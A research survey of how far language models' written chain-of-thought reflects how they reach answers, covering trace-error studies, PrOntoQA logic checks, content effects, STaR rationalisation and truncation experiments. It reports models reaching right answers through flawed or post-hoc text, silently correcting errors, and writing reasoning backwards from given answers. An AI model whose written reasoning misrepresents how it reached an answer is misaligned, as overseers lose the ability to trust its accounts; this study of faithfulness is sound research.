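LaMDA may be an extreme case. On AQuA, a set of five-option math questions, it scored 20.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, while guessing would give 20%. By this arithmetic, nearly all of its right answers on AQuA were lucky, compared with only one or two in 50 on GSM8K. A rate of flawed reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were possible and how often the model was right.

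The formula assumes that a model without sound reasoning is equally likely to pick any option, but a shortcut can raise its accuracy above chance, and a systematic misreading can lower it below chance. On open-ended questions, too, the structure of a problem can make the wrong method give the right number, as it did with the penguins.

On commonsense questions, it can also be hard to tell whether there is any reasoning to assess. Asked what a person is building when beginning work, LaMDA wrote that the answer must be something that is built, that only momentum is built, and that the answer is therefore momentum, which was the right option. Asked what a dog needs besides water and nourishment, it similarly wrote that only a bone is something a dog needs, but the right option was "lots of attention". Both texts assert their choice without giving a reason for it, so a reader who called the first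 one sound would be judging only its answer.

### Sensible reasoning before a wrong choice

Multiple-choice questions also make it easier for a model to reason soundly and still give a wrong answer, because it has to turn its conclusion into a letter. In another example, LaMDA had to choose what you wait alongside in a reception area. Its reasoning correctly concluded that it is people, option (d), but it then answered (e), "hotels".

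Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported similar mismatches that May in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They got text-davinci-002 to write out its reasoning without demonstrations by starting its reply with "Let's think step by step". They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" and had the model finish the sentence. The reasoning did not raise accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. But in a random selection of the outputs, they often found the reasoning sensible even where the final choice was wrong.

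One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The options include a child's room, a boy's bedroom, the owner's home and a house. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, which is likely to be in a house, so the car is likely to be in a house. It chose "house", but the answer key has "child's room". The reasoning is hard to fault, and the question arguably has several good answers. The model chose "child's room" when it answered without writing anything first, so the reasoning seems to have led it away from the expected answer.

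Another question was what is necessary for getting in shape. The model listed regular exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, then answered "B, C, and D" (exercise, muscle tone and sweat). The right option is exercise. Kojima and colleagues present this as a case where the model could not choose one option. But their scoring program takes the first capital letter in the answer, so it would have taken B and marked the answer correct.

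They saw a different problem on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model tended to reach the right result and then add unnecessary steps that made its answer wrong, so sound reasoning appeared above a wrong answer. These cases suggest that the later steps influenced the answer. If the model had computed the right number in advance and not used its text, the extra steps should not have changed the answer.

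### Training on answers and training on steps

Checking only the final answer does not distinguish a good solution from a nonsensical one that reached the right answer by luck. This matters more when the check also determines what a model learns from. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested the effect on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Outcome-based feedback depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process-based feedback applies to each step.

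In the most outcome-based version, the researchers gave the model five demonstrations and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They used a program to select the solutions that ended in the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

They also trained reward models, networks that score solutions. One learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and another learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, the main model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a program picked one by majority vote on the final answer or by using a reward model's scores.

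Uesato and colleagues define trace error as the share of right answers whose text contains at least one wrong step. They count the final answer as a step, so a wrong answer can never have an error-free trace. They showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the test to become annotators. The annotators marked 200 right answers from each of ten versions of the system, with more than one person marking the same answers.

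The table shows percentages for seven of the ten. In the last column, the low end of each range counts only the texts that both annotators marked as wrong, and the high end counts those that at least one marked as wrong.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
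| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then reward-model scores | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |

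In the first two rows, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained model reached right answers through flawed reasoning much more often. The ranges overlap, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain, but the gap appears again in the third and fourth rows, where a reward model chose the solutions.

In one problem, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that Tyrion goes out 6 masks a day and that a day has 2 days in it, multiplied 6 by 2, and correctly answered 12. According to the paper, this is a hand-picked, especially bad example. The calculation is right and only the words around it are nonsense, and training on final answers does not directly reward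 a model for fixing the words.

The reward model trained on answers matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the final answer. They caution that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, many bad solutions would end in the right answer, so a reward model would probably learn less about the steps.

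The paper's abstract reports a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 3.4% is in the last row of the table. The paper's conclusion attributes it to the system in the fifth row, which had 3.5%, but that difference is far smaller than the disagreement among the annotators. The 14.0% is more doubtful. Uesato and colleagues attribute it to earlier work with PaLM, which is not among the ten systems their annotators marked, and they give no range for it. It equals 7 in 50, the number of imperfect texts in the caption from Wei and colleagues' appendix. If it comes from there, it describes LaMDA, and different readers produced it under a different standard. The comparisons within the table are better evidence, because the starting model and the annotators were the same throughout.

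Even those annotators often disagreed about right answers. They gave the same verdict on 87% of them, but most of the texts had no errors, so two people marking at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 80% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Agreement was much higher on the training solutions, with a kappa of 0.915 for finding the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues think this is because a wrong answer usually comes from one obvious mistake, while a mistake on the way to a right answer is subtler.

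They also print five randomly chosen trace errors, which vary a lot in seriousness. They would have accepted one of the five, which an annotator rejected because of a blank line. In another, the model multiplies 60 cookies by 0.1000000000000002 dollars and gets the correct $6. So a trace error rate of 12% or 20% doesn't mean the model reasoned badly in all of those cases. PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles from the same year, avoided this kind of disagreement because a program could check each step.

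### Harder problems and newer models

More recent counts also depend heavily on the standard for sound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded competition solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two early-2025 reasoning models trained with rewards for right final answers. The models got 117 of 146 problems right, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those right answers. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 of 31 answers were right, none with sound reasoning.

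This is a much higher rate of flawed reasoning than anyone found on GSM8K, but the graders applied the standard of a proof, in which every step must follow from the previous ones without gaps. One of their error categories, solution by guess, covers a model that tries a few small cases, spots a pattern and gives the answer it suggests. That isn't a proof, but it may be how the model got the answer, in which case the text would be faithful even though the reasoning is unsound.

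Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked more closely at what the errors did. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained at least one false step, which is about 16%. The errors fell into four groups:

- Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned, or the model openly repaired them.
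- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in numbers or algebra that could not change the answer.
- Two were real failures in the argument for the answer.

So the rate is 16% for any false step but only about 1% for a broken argument. The labels are not certain, since the physicists and a separate panel of language models agreed in 79.3% of cases on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 disagreements.

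Both flawed arguments led to right answers because the questions didn't require precise answers. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violinist fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued instead that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency. This part of the question had only two possible answers, so a wrong argument had a good chance of leading to the right one. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still right.

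Yeadon and colleagues also found that the answer key was wrong for 16 of 99 questions they reviewed closely. They used corrected answers in their own study, but a researcher who trusted the original key could have recorded a correct solution as sound reasoning with a wrong answer.

### Right answers that depart from the text

A model sometimes gives the right answer even though its written reasoning contains an error that should have made the answer wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, but a few lines later uses 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. They conclude that the model must have reached its answer through computation that the text does not describe.

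That must be true of the 13, which cannot have come from the 16, but it may not be true of much else. The model still has the question in its context when it writes the later line, so it could work out the side again and get it right this time. The 16 would then be a slip in writing that the model corrected without saying so, and the rest of the text could still have contributed to the answer.

A slip is a less likely explanation when the result of the written reasoning has nothing in common with the final answer. The grading instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) include a category for solutions that suddenly arrive at the right answer after invalid steps. In the example, a model sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. The model may have remembered the answer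 from training, or it may have solved the problem correctly without writing the solution down.

Memorization probably explains many of these cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search of newer models' solutions that found silent corrections only where the question was probably in the model's training data. Every dataset in the search included questions old enough to have been in that data.

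Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied how models recover from errors in their reasoning text. They call a recovery unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer but the text remains invalid. Models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context gave more evidence for the right answer. But these factors affected faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, so Yee and colleagues think separate mechanisms are responsible. If they are right, a single rate for right answers with wrong text combines different kinds of behaviour.

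Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written steps do not necessarily represent a model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network.

In one of their five random examples, a correct final answer follows an arithmetic error. Julia's boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows, and she has 80 feet to go. The model wrote that 80 × 0.2 is 1.6, repeated that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gave the correct answer, 16. The transcript doesn't show how this happened. The model may have reached 16 by another route, it may have misplaced the decimal point and then corrected it, or the program may have recorded the answer incorrectly. To find out whether the model was using the text, an experimenter would have to change it, as in the bakery example, and let the model finish again.

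## What did checking each written step against formal logic show?

Saparov and He (2022) built PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with sentences so simple that a program can translate each written step into formal logic and check it. Their paper, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found that text-davinci-002 mostly wrote valid steps, even about imaginary creatures. Its failures usually began with a valid step that led away from the answer.

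Saparov and He were concerned that a model might answer ordinary test questions by recalling facts it learned in training, or by using a pattern in the question that gives the answer away.

### Puzzles with a single proof

PrOntoQA generates each puzzle from an ontology, which here means a hierarchy of concepts. A program builds a puzzle in four steps:

1. It creates a chain of 3 to 10 concepts, each a subtype of the next, and gives them properties. In one example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. Carnivores also have the property of not being herbivorous.
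2. It picks a concept at random and invents an individual of that type, such as Fae the cat. It then moves up the chain for a set number of steps and stops at a concept or a property. This route is the puzzle's only proof.
3. It writes out the hierarchy as the text of the puzzle, and the proof as a reference chain of thought. Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so she is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous, so she isn't either.
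4. It asks whether a statement is true or false, choosing at random between the proof's conclusion and the opposite.

Every inference in these proofs uses one rule, modus ponens. The premises are ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), meaning everything that is f is also g, and f(a), meaning a is f. The conclusion is g(a). In the example, f means "is a cat", g means "is a carnivore", and a is Fae.

A model can solve these puzzles in their basic form without following the proof. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, only one sentence states what is or isn't a vertebrate, and the model can copy the answer from it. Text-davinci-002 got nearly all such puzzles right. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate". In two of the puzzles they print, the unrelated concept appears nowhere else,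 which might still be a clue. But the model did so badly on the hardest puzzles that it can't have made much use of it.

The puzzles use three kinds of hierarchy. True hierarchies describe the real world. False ones arrange real words in a random order, so a puzzle may state that all mammals are cats. Fictional ones use made-up words such as "wumpus", so a model has no facts about them to recall.

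### From sentences back to logic

A second program parses each sentence the model writes and tries to prove it from the puzzle and the model's earlier sentences. Saparov and He classify every step in three ways:

- Validity. A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only rule in the demonstrations. "Fae is a carnivore" is strictly valid once the text says that she is a cat. A step is broadly valid if it needs another rule, as when a model combines two general statements to get "Cats are mammals". "Every carnivore is a cat" is invalid.
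- Atomicity. An atomic step applies the rule once. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but not atomic, because it skips a step.
- Utility. A step is misleading if it starts from statements in the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. Once the text has established that Fae is a carnivore, "Fae is a mammal" is valid, but it does nothing to show that she isn't herbivorous.

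A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps connects the premises to the right conclusion, even if the text also contains bad steps. The strict measure accepts only steps that are strictly valid, atomic and not misleading. The most permissive measure also accepts broadly valid steps and steps that skip intermediate ones. If a model writes only that Fae is a cat and is therefore not herbivorous, its proof fails the strict measure but passes the most permissive one.

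### What the models wrote

In September 2022, Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 puzzles each on the original GPT-3 and five related OpenAI models. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations. The experiments varied the kind of hierarchy, the length of the proof (one, three or five steps), and whether the puzzle's sentences followed the order of the proof or reversed it.

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled one-step and three-step proofs well, but on five-step fictional puzzles with reversed sentences, only 54.5% of its proofs passed the permissive measure.

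Its individual steps were much better than that figure suggests. In the five-step fictional puzzles, about 93% of steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. (The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100.) But a complete five-step proof takes 11 sentences, so if each sentence had an independent 93% chance of being valid, only about 45% of texts would be valid throughout.

Saparov and He found, though, that the first departure from the ideal proof in a failed attempt was far more often a valid but misleading step than an invalid one. In one puzzle, Alex is a zumpus, and five steps lead to the conclusion that Alex is not hot. The model correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus". It then used the fact that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the fact that they are not hot, and continued to the top of the hierarchy. There it invented a rule, that numpuses are jompuses, which took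 it back to the bottom. It finally wrote that Alex is feisty and answered "True", although the question was whether Alex is hot.

Saparov and He conclude that the model could draw single inferences but was bad at planning which one to draw. Other researchers built systems that choose facts and draw conclusions in separate steps. Saparov and He tried two ways to improve the planning, and neither made much difference. The first sampled 40 proofs per puzzle and took the one with the most support, which scored 56%. The second used demonstrations that explored a wrong path before finding the right one, which scored 55%. Each test used 100 puzzles, too few to detect a small improvement.

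Some correct proofs also contained misleading or invalid steps, so the model could sometimes depart from the reference proof and later return to it. The longer it stayed away, the less likely it was to return.

### Do right answers show right reasoning?

Across the 48 experiments, final-answer accuracy correlated poorly with strict proof accuracy but well with permissive proof accuracy. Saparov and He concluded that final-answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning and that the strict measure may underrate models.

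The correlation between right answers and good proofs counts against the simplest sceptical view of chain of thought, that the model guesses an answer and surrounds it with irrelevant text, because that view gives no reason to expect such a correlation. Failures like the one about Alex also fit the idea that the model was working from its text, since the answer went wrong after the text had gone astray. They do not prove it, because a confusing puzzle could spoil both the text and the answer.

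However, the agreement is between averages for whole experiments. If 60% of the answers and 60% of the proofs in an experiment are correct, as few as a third of the correct answers might come with correct proofs.

The permissive measure is also easy to satisfy. Under the published algorithm, a text passes if it contains the right concluding sentence, however the model reached it, because that sentence always follows from the puzzle. In a puzzle about whether Polly is angry, the model went past the concept it needed, made up the rule that wumpuses are not angry, and wrongly concluded that Polly is not angry. If the puzzle's facts had implied that Polly is not angry, the same text would have counted as a correct proof.

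A model that guesses the concluding sentence therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and Saparov and He describe results near 50% as chance. A model's "True" or "False" will normally match its concluding sentence, so final answers and permissive proof accuracy should agree closely even if the model jumps to its conclusions. The counts of step types are better evidence that text-davinci-002 mostly didn't jump to its conclusions, since nearly all its steps on the fictional puzzles were small and valid.

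Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, checked problem by problem whether right answers came with valid solutions. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on computer-generated math problems whose solutions a program can check. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid solutions nearly always went together. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed up to 23. On the hardest problems, 58% of answers were right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid solutions. More than half of the invalid solutions had the correct form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error a casual reader could miss. Final answers may therefore be a fair guide to reasoning quality on familiar problems but a worse one on unfamiliar problems.

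Newer models do well on PrOntoQA itself. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested models dating from 2023 to 2025 on problems with false hierarchies, distractors and proofs of one to three steps. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's o3 answered 96.7% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%. In at least 99% of those correct answers, the text contained every fact and rule the proof needed.

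Even so, a model may write a proof step that it would reject elsewhere. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models released since late 2024 write and check proofs in simple formal notation. The models often wrote inferences in their proofs that they correctly rejected when shown the same inferences in isolation.

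### Knowledge that the text leaves out

The model text-davinci-002 did much better on the true hierarchies than on the fictional ones, and its accuracy did not fall when the proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using knowledge from training to skip steps. A model that has learned in training that cats are vertebrates can reach that conclusion without going through carnivores and mammals. It did slightly worse on the false hierarchies, where that knowledge did not help, than on the fictional ones.

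So something the text doesn't mention helped produce the answers. A reader who sees "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate" can confirm that this follows from the puzzle, but can't tell whether the model used the puzzle or its memory. Knowledge could also help less directly, by making the model more likely to pick the right fact when it has several to choose from. In that case the model might still reason through the written steps, but they would not show why it chose them.

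Psychologists call this kind of influence a content effect. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, even when asked only whether it is logically valid. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (July 2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the same bias in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. One of their tasks used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. But the conclusion is tempting because it is true.

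Without demonstrations, Chinchilla called most arguments with believable conclusions valid, whether or not they were, and strongly tended to call arguments with unbelievable conclusions invalid. But believability made little difference when the model had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all the possible ones. It was right 70–80% of the time on that task, compared with 8% by chance.

The model that Dasgupta and colleagues tested wrote no reasoning before answering, and they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Their results show that a question's content can influence the answer directly, without any intermediate text, but not how much of that influence remains when the model writes out its steps.

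Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models both ways. They measured the content effect as the average of two gaps in accuracy:

CE = ½[(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))],

where A is the share of syllogisms of each type that the model judges correctly. A score of 0 means that believability has no overall effect, and 1 means that it decides every judgment. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it reasoned in writing first. Qwen3-14B went from 0.213 to 0.014. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 61% to 93%.

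Writing the steps changed how these models reached their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text is only decoration, but the bias did not disappear completely. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the models represent "valid" and "believable" in similar ways internally, and that adding the pattern for "believable" to a model's activity could change whether it classified an argument as valid.

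### Valid steps that may not have mattered

A program that checks validity can show that a conclusion follows from the text, but not that the model needed the text to reach it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends such mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility, but treats validity as evidence of reasoning ability, which it distinguishes from the quality of an explanation.

McGinness and Baumgartner found that the 2023 version of GPT-4, given a plain prompt, usually replied with just "True" or "False". It was right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they asked it to think step by step, it was right only 75% of the time, although 92% of those right answers came with complete reasoning. The model could evidently solve many of these puzzles without writing out any reasoning, so a complete proof above a right answer does not show that the answer came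 from the proof.

Text can also help a model without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on solutions in which they had shuffled 10% of the words or symbols in each sentence that came before the answer. None of the model's own solutions passed the check, yet it got 60% of the hardest problems right, about the same as the model trained on clean solutions. Light shuffling leaves most of the numbers and names in place, so the text may still have contained the information the model needed.

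Another model, trained on solutions to different problems, learned to write irrelevant solutions but still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations. On the hardest problems it got about 17% right, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. These small models could therefore solve the easy problems without relevant written steps, but needed them for the hard ones.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) reports a direct measurement of how much each step matters. The researchers had small Qwen3 models solve math problems, then stopped each solution after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) the same probability once it has added step a. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

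A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made an error. The probability of reaching its final answer did not change after the first check, but it rose from about 52% to about 94% after the second, when the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point. Both steps look like sensible self-checking, and a reader could not tell from the wording which one mattered.

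Steps like the second were rare. For the smallest model, with its long "thinking" mode turned off, about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. That is probably an underestimate, because the method is conservative and detected only about half of the 15-point changes in simulations.

The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. Noise in the measurements limited how high these judges could score, and the best one reached only a ninth of that limit on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Models trained for the task reached about half of the limit on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on solutions with right answers. Some of the important steps in the wrong solutions may have been easy to find, since the important step was often the one that stated the answer.

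Advantage measures how much a step changes the expected outcome, compared with what the model would have written on average. If a strong model would write "Fae is a carnivore" every time, that step has zero advantage, even if the model goes on to use it. Advantage therefore doesn't measure whether the answer depends on a step that the model always writes. By contrast, the step from dumpuses to vumpuses in the puzzle about Alex was valid but probably made the right answer much less likely.

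## Was the answer settled before the reasoning was written?

A written step can change a model's answer only if the model has not settled on one before writing that step. In 2022 the evidence was indirect. Researchers compared how often models were right with and without reasoning text, and one group had a model write reasoning towards an answer it already had. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning to see what they would answer, which the 2022 experiments had not done. Other researchers have since looked for the answer in the network's internal activity. The later work suggests that models often have an answer to easy questions before they write anything, but usually form their answers to harder questions as they write.

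### Moving the reasoning after the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting might raise accuracy even if the model makes no use of what it writes. Wei and colleagues tested two ways this could happen, one of which is that the demonstrations remind the model of relevant knowledge. To check this, they moved the reasoning in each demonstration to after the answer, as in Ye and Durrett's predict-then-explain format, so that the model still saw worked reasoning but had to answer before writing its own.

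The extra tokens might instead help by giving the network more computation. In a test of this idea, the model wrote a row of dots before answering. On math problems, it wrote one dot for each character in the problem's equation.

The table shows the percentage of questions that LaMDA answered correctly.

| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Reasoning after the answer | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
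| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Coin flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Joining last letters | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 61.6 |

Neither variant did much better than answering immediately. The clearest example is the coin-flip task. In a typical question, a coin starts heads up, Maybelle flips it, Shalonda does not, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The model writes that the coin was flipped once, that one is an odd number, and that the coin is therefore tails up. LaMDA was almost always right when it wrote the count first, but did no better than guessing when it had to answer first. Writing the count must therefore have changed its answer on about half of the questions.

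The test with dots is weaker evidence than the test with reordering, because a row of dots as long as an equation is much shorter than a chain of thought and so gives the network less extra computation than the reasoning text did.

### What the averages leave open

Average accuracy can hide many answers that the model already had. Suppose a model gets a share d of the questions right without reasoning text and a share c right with it. It can't get more than d right both ways. So of the answers it gets right with the text, the share it could also reach without the text is at most

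d / c.

LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K without chain-of-thought and 14.3% with it, so at most 45% of the answers it got right with chain-of-thought could also have been right without it. On sports understanding, LaMDA scored 59.5% and 85.8%, which gives a limit of 69%. The larger PaLM scored 80.5% and 95.4% on the same task, for a limit of 84%. One sports question asks whether it is plausible that Joao Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The reasoning text states that he is a soccer player and that the championship belongs to American football. A model that has learned both facts might well classify the sentence as implausible before writing either of them down.

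Lucky guesses inflate the ratio on two-option questions. The ratio is 49% for the coin flips, but LaMDA's immediate answers there were evidently random, so the matches were coincidences. Many of the matches on sports understanding may be coincidences too. If LaMDA could reliably answer 19% of those questions immediately and picked at random on the rest, it would score 59.5%, which is its actual score without the reasoning. In that case, it could reliably have given at most 22% of its right chain-of-thought answers immediately.

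The ratio also depends on the wording of the prompt that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it under one wording, which would limit the overlap to 23%. With a plainer wording, "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, so the ratio sets no limit. The 12.7% score is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

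Sometimes reasoning lowers accuracy. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with reasoning, although the same prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. Wei and colleagues, who used demonstrations, saw a similar fall on CommonsenseQA for text-davinci-002, from 79.5% to 73.5%. Given the CommonsenseQA figures, the model could have reached all its right answers without the reasoning text. But the text must have changed some answers, because accuracy fell. In Kojima and colleagues' test, at least 4% of the questions went from right to wrong.

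The ratio doesn't cover wrong answers, which a model could also settle early. It also doesn't show how the model reached a particular right answer, because a model that could have answered immediately may still rely on its reasoning text once it has written some.

### Reasoning written backwards

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described a training method that deliberately produces reasoning from answers. They wanted a model to learn from its own chains of thought, starting with only a few human-written ones. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Each round of training has four steps:

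1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question, and a program keeps the texts that end in the right answer.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes new reasoning in the same style. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation.
3. The program keeps the new texts that reach the right answer and deletes the hints, as if the model had thought of the reasoning unaided.
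4. The researchers train the original model on both sets of texts, and use the result for the next round.

The prompt includes a worked example about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with the option "grocery cart" labeled "correct". Nothing in the reasoning below it reveals that the writer had the answer first. The written explanation is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense.

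Without the second step, the model never trains on the questions it fails. The full method reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% that other researchers got by training a model 30 times larger on the task.

*STaR* shows that a language model, given the answer to a question it had just got wrong, can write an ordinary-looking chain of thought that leads to that answer. It doesn't show that models work backwards from an answer when nobody gives them one. Reasoning written this way may still be a good argument, as the one about the grocery cart arguably is.

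### Cutting the text short

The first direct test came in July 2023. Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. They then changed the text in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence, including before the first, and made the model answer immediately.
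- They replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, then let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole text with filler, rows of dots of various lengths up to that of the longest chain of thought for the question.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the text without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.

In the table, the first score is roughly how often a shortened text led to a different answer from the full one, averaged over the cut points. The second score measures the same thing for texts with inserted mistakes. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

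| Questions | Text cut short | Mistake inserted | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
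| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Compared with no reasoning, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning can miss much of the reasoning's effect. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better, so accuracy rose by only 1 point.

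In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. The model was clearly using the number in its written reasoning, even though the correct one was still in the question.

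An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model keeps writing after the inserted mistake and may correct it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that a capable model given a mistake in its reasoning must either follow it to a wrong answer or give the correct answer despite it. Most users would prefer the correct answer, but giving it counts as unfaithful.

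The filler did not raise accuracy on any task, even when it was as long as the longest chain of thought. This addresses a limitation of Wei and colleagues' test, which used only a short row of dots. Rewording the chain of thought barely affected accuracy, so its benefit did not depend on a code hidden in the choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. In addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, larger models again depended less on the written reasoning, and each model depended on it less when there were fewer numbers to add. Whether an answer comes early therefore depends on both the task and whether the model can do it without writing.

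They did not assume that settling on an answer early made the text unfaithful. Reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still describe the real grounds for it, and reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful in other ways. They also acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's internal process.

### Looking for the answer inside the network

Some later experiments used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its internal state. Cox and colleagues applied one at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. They tested five small models from 2024, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of two-option question.

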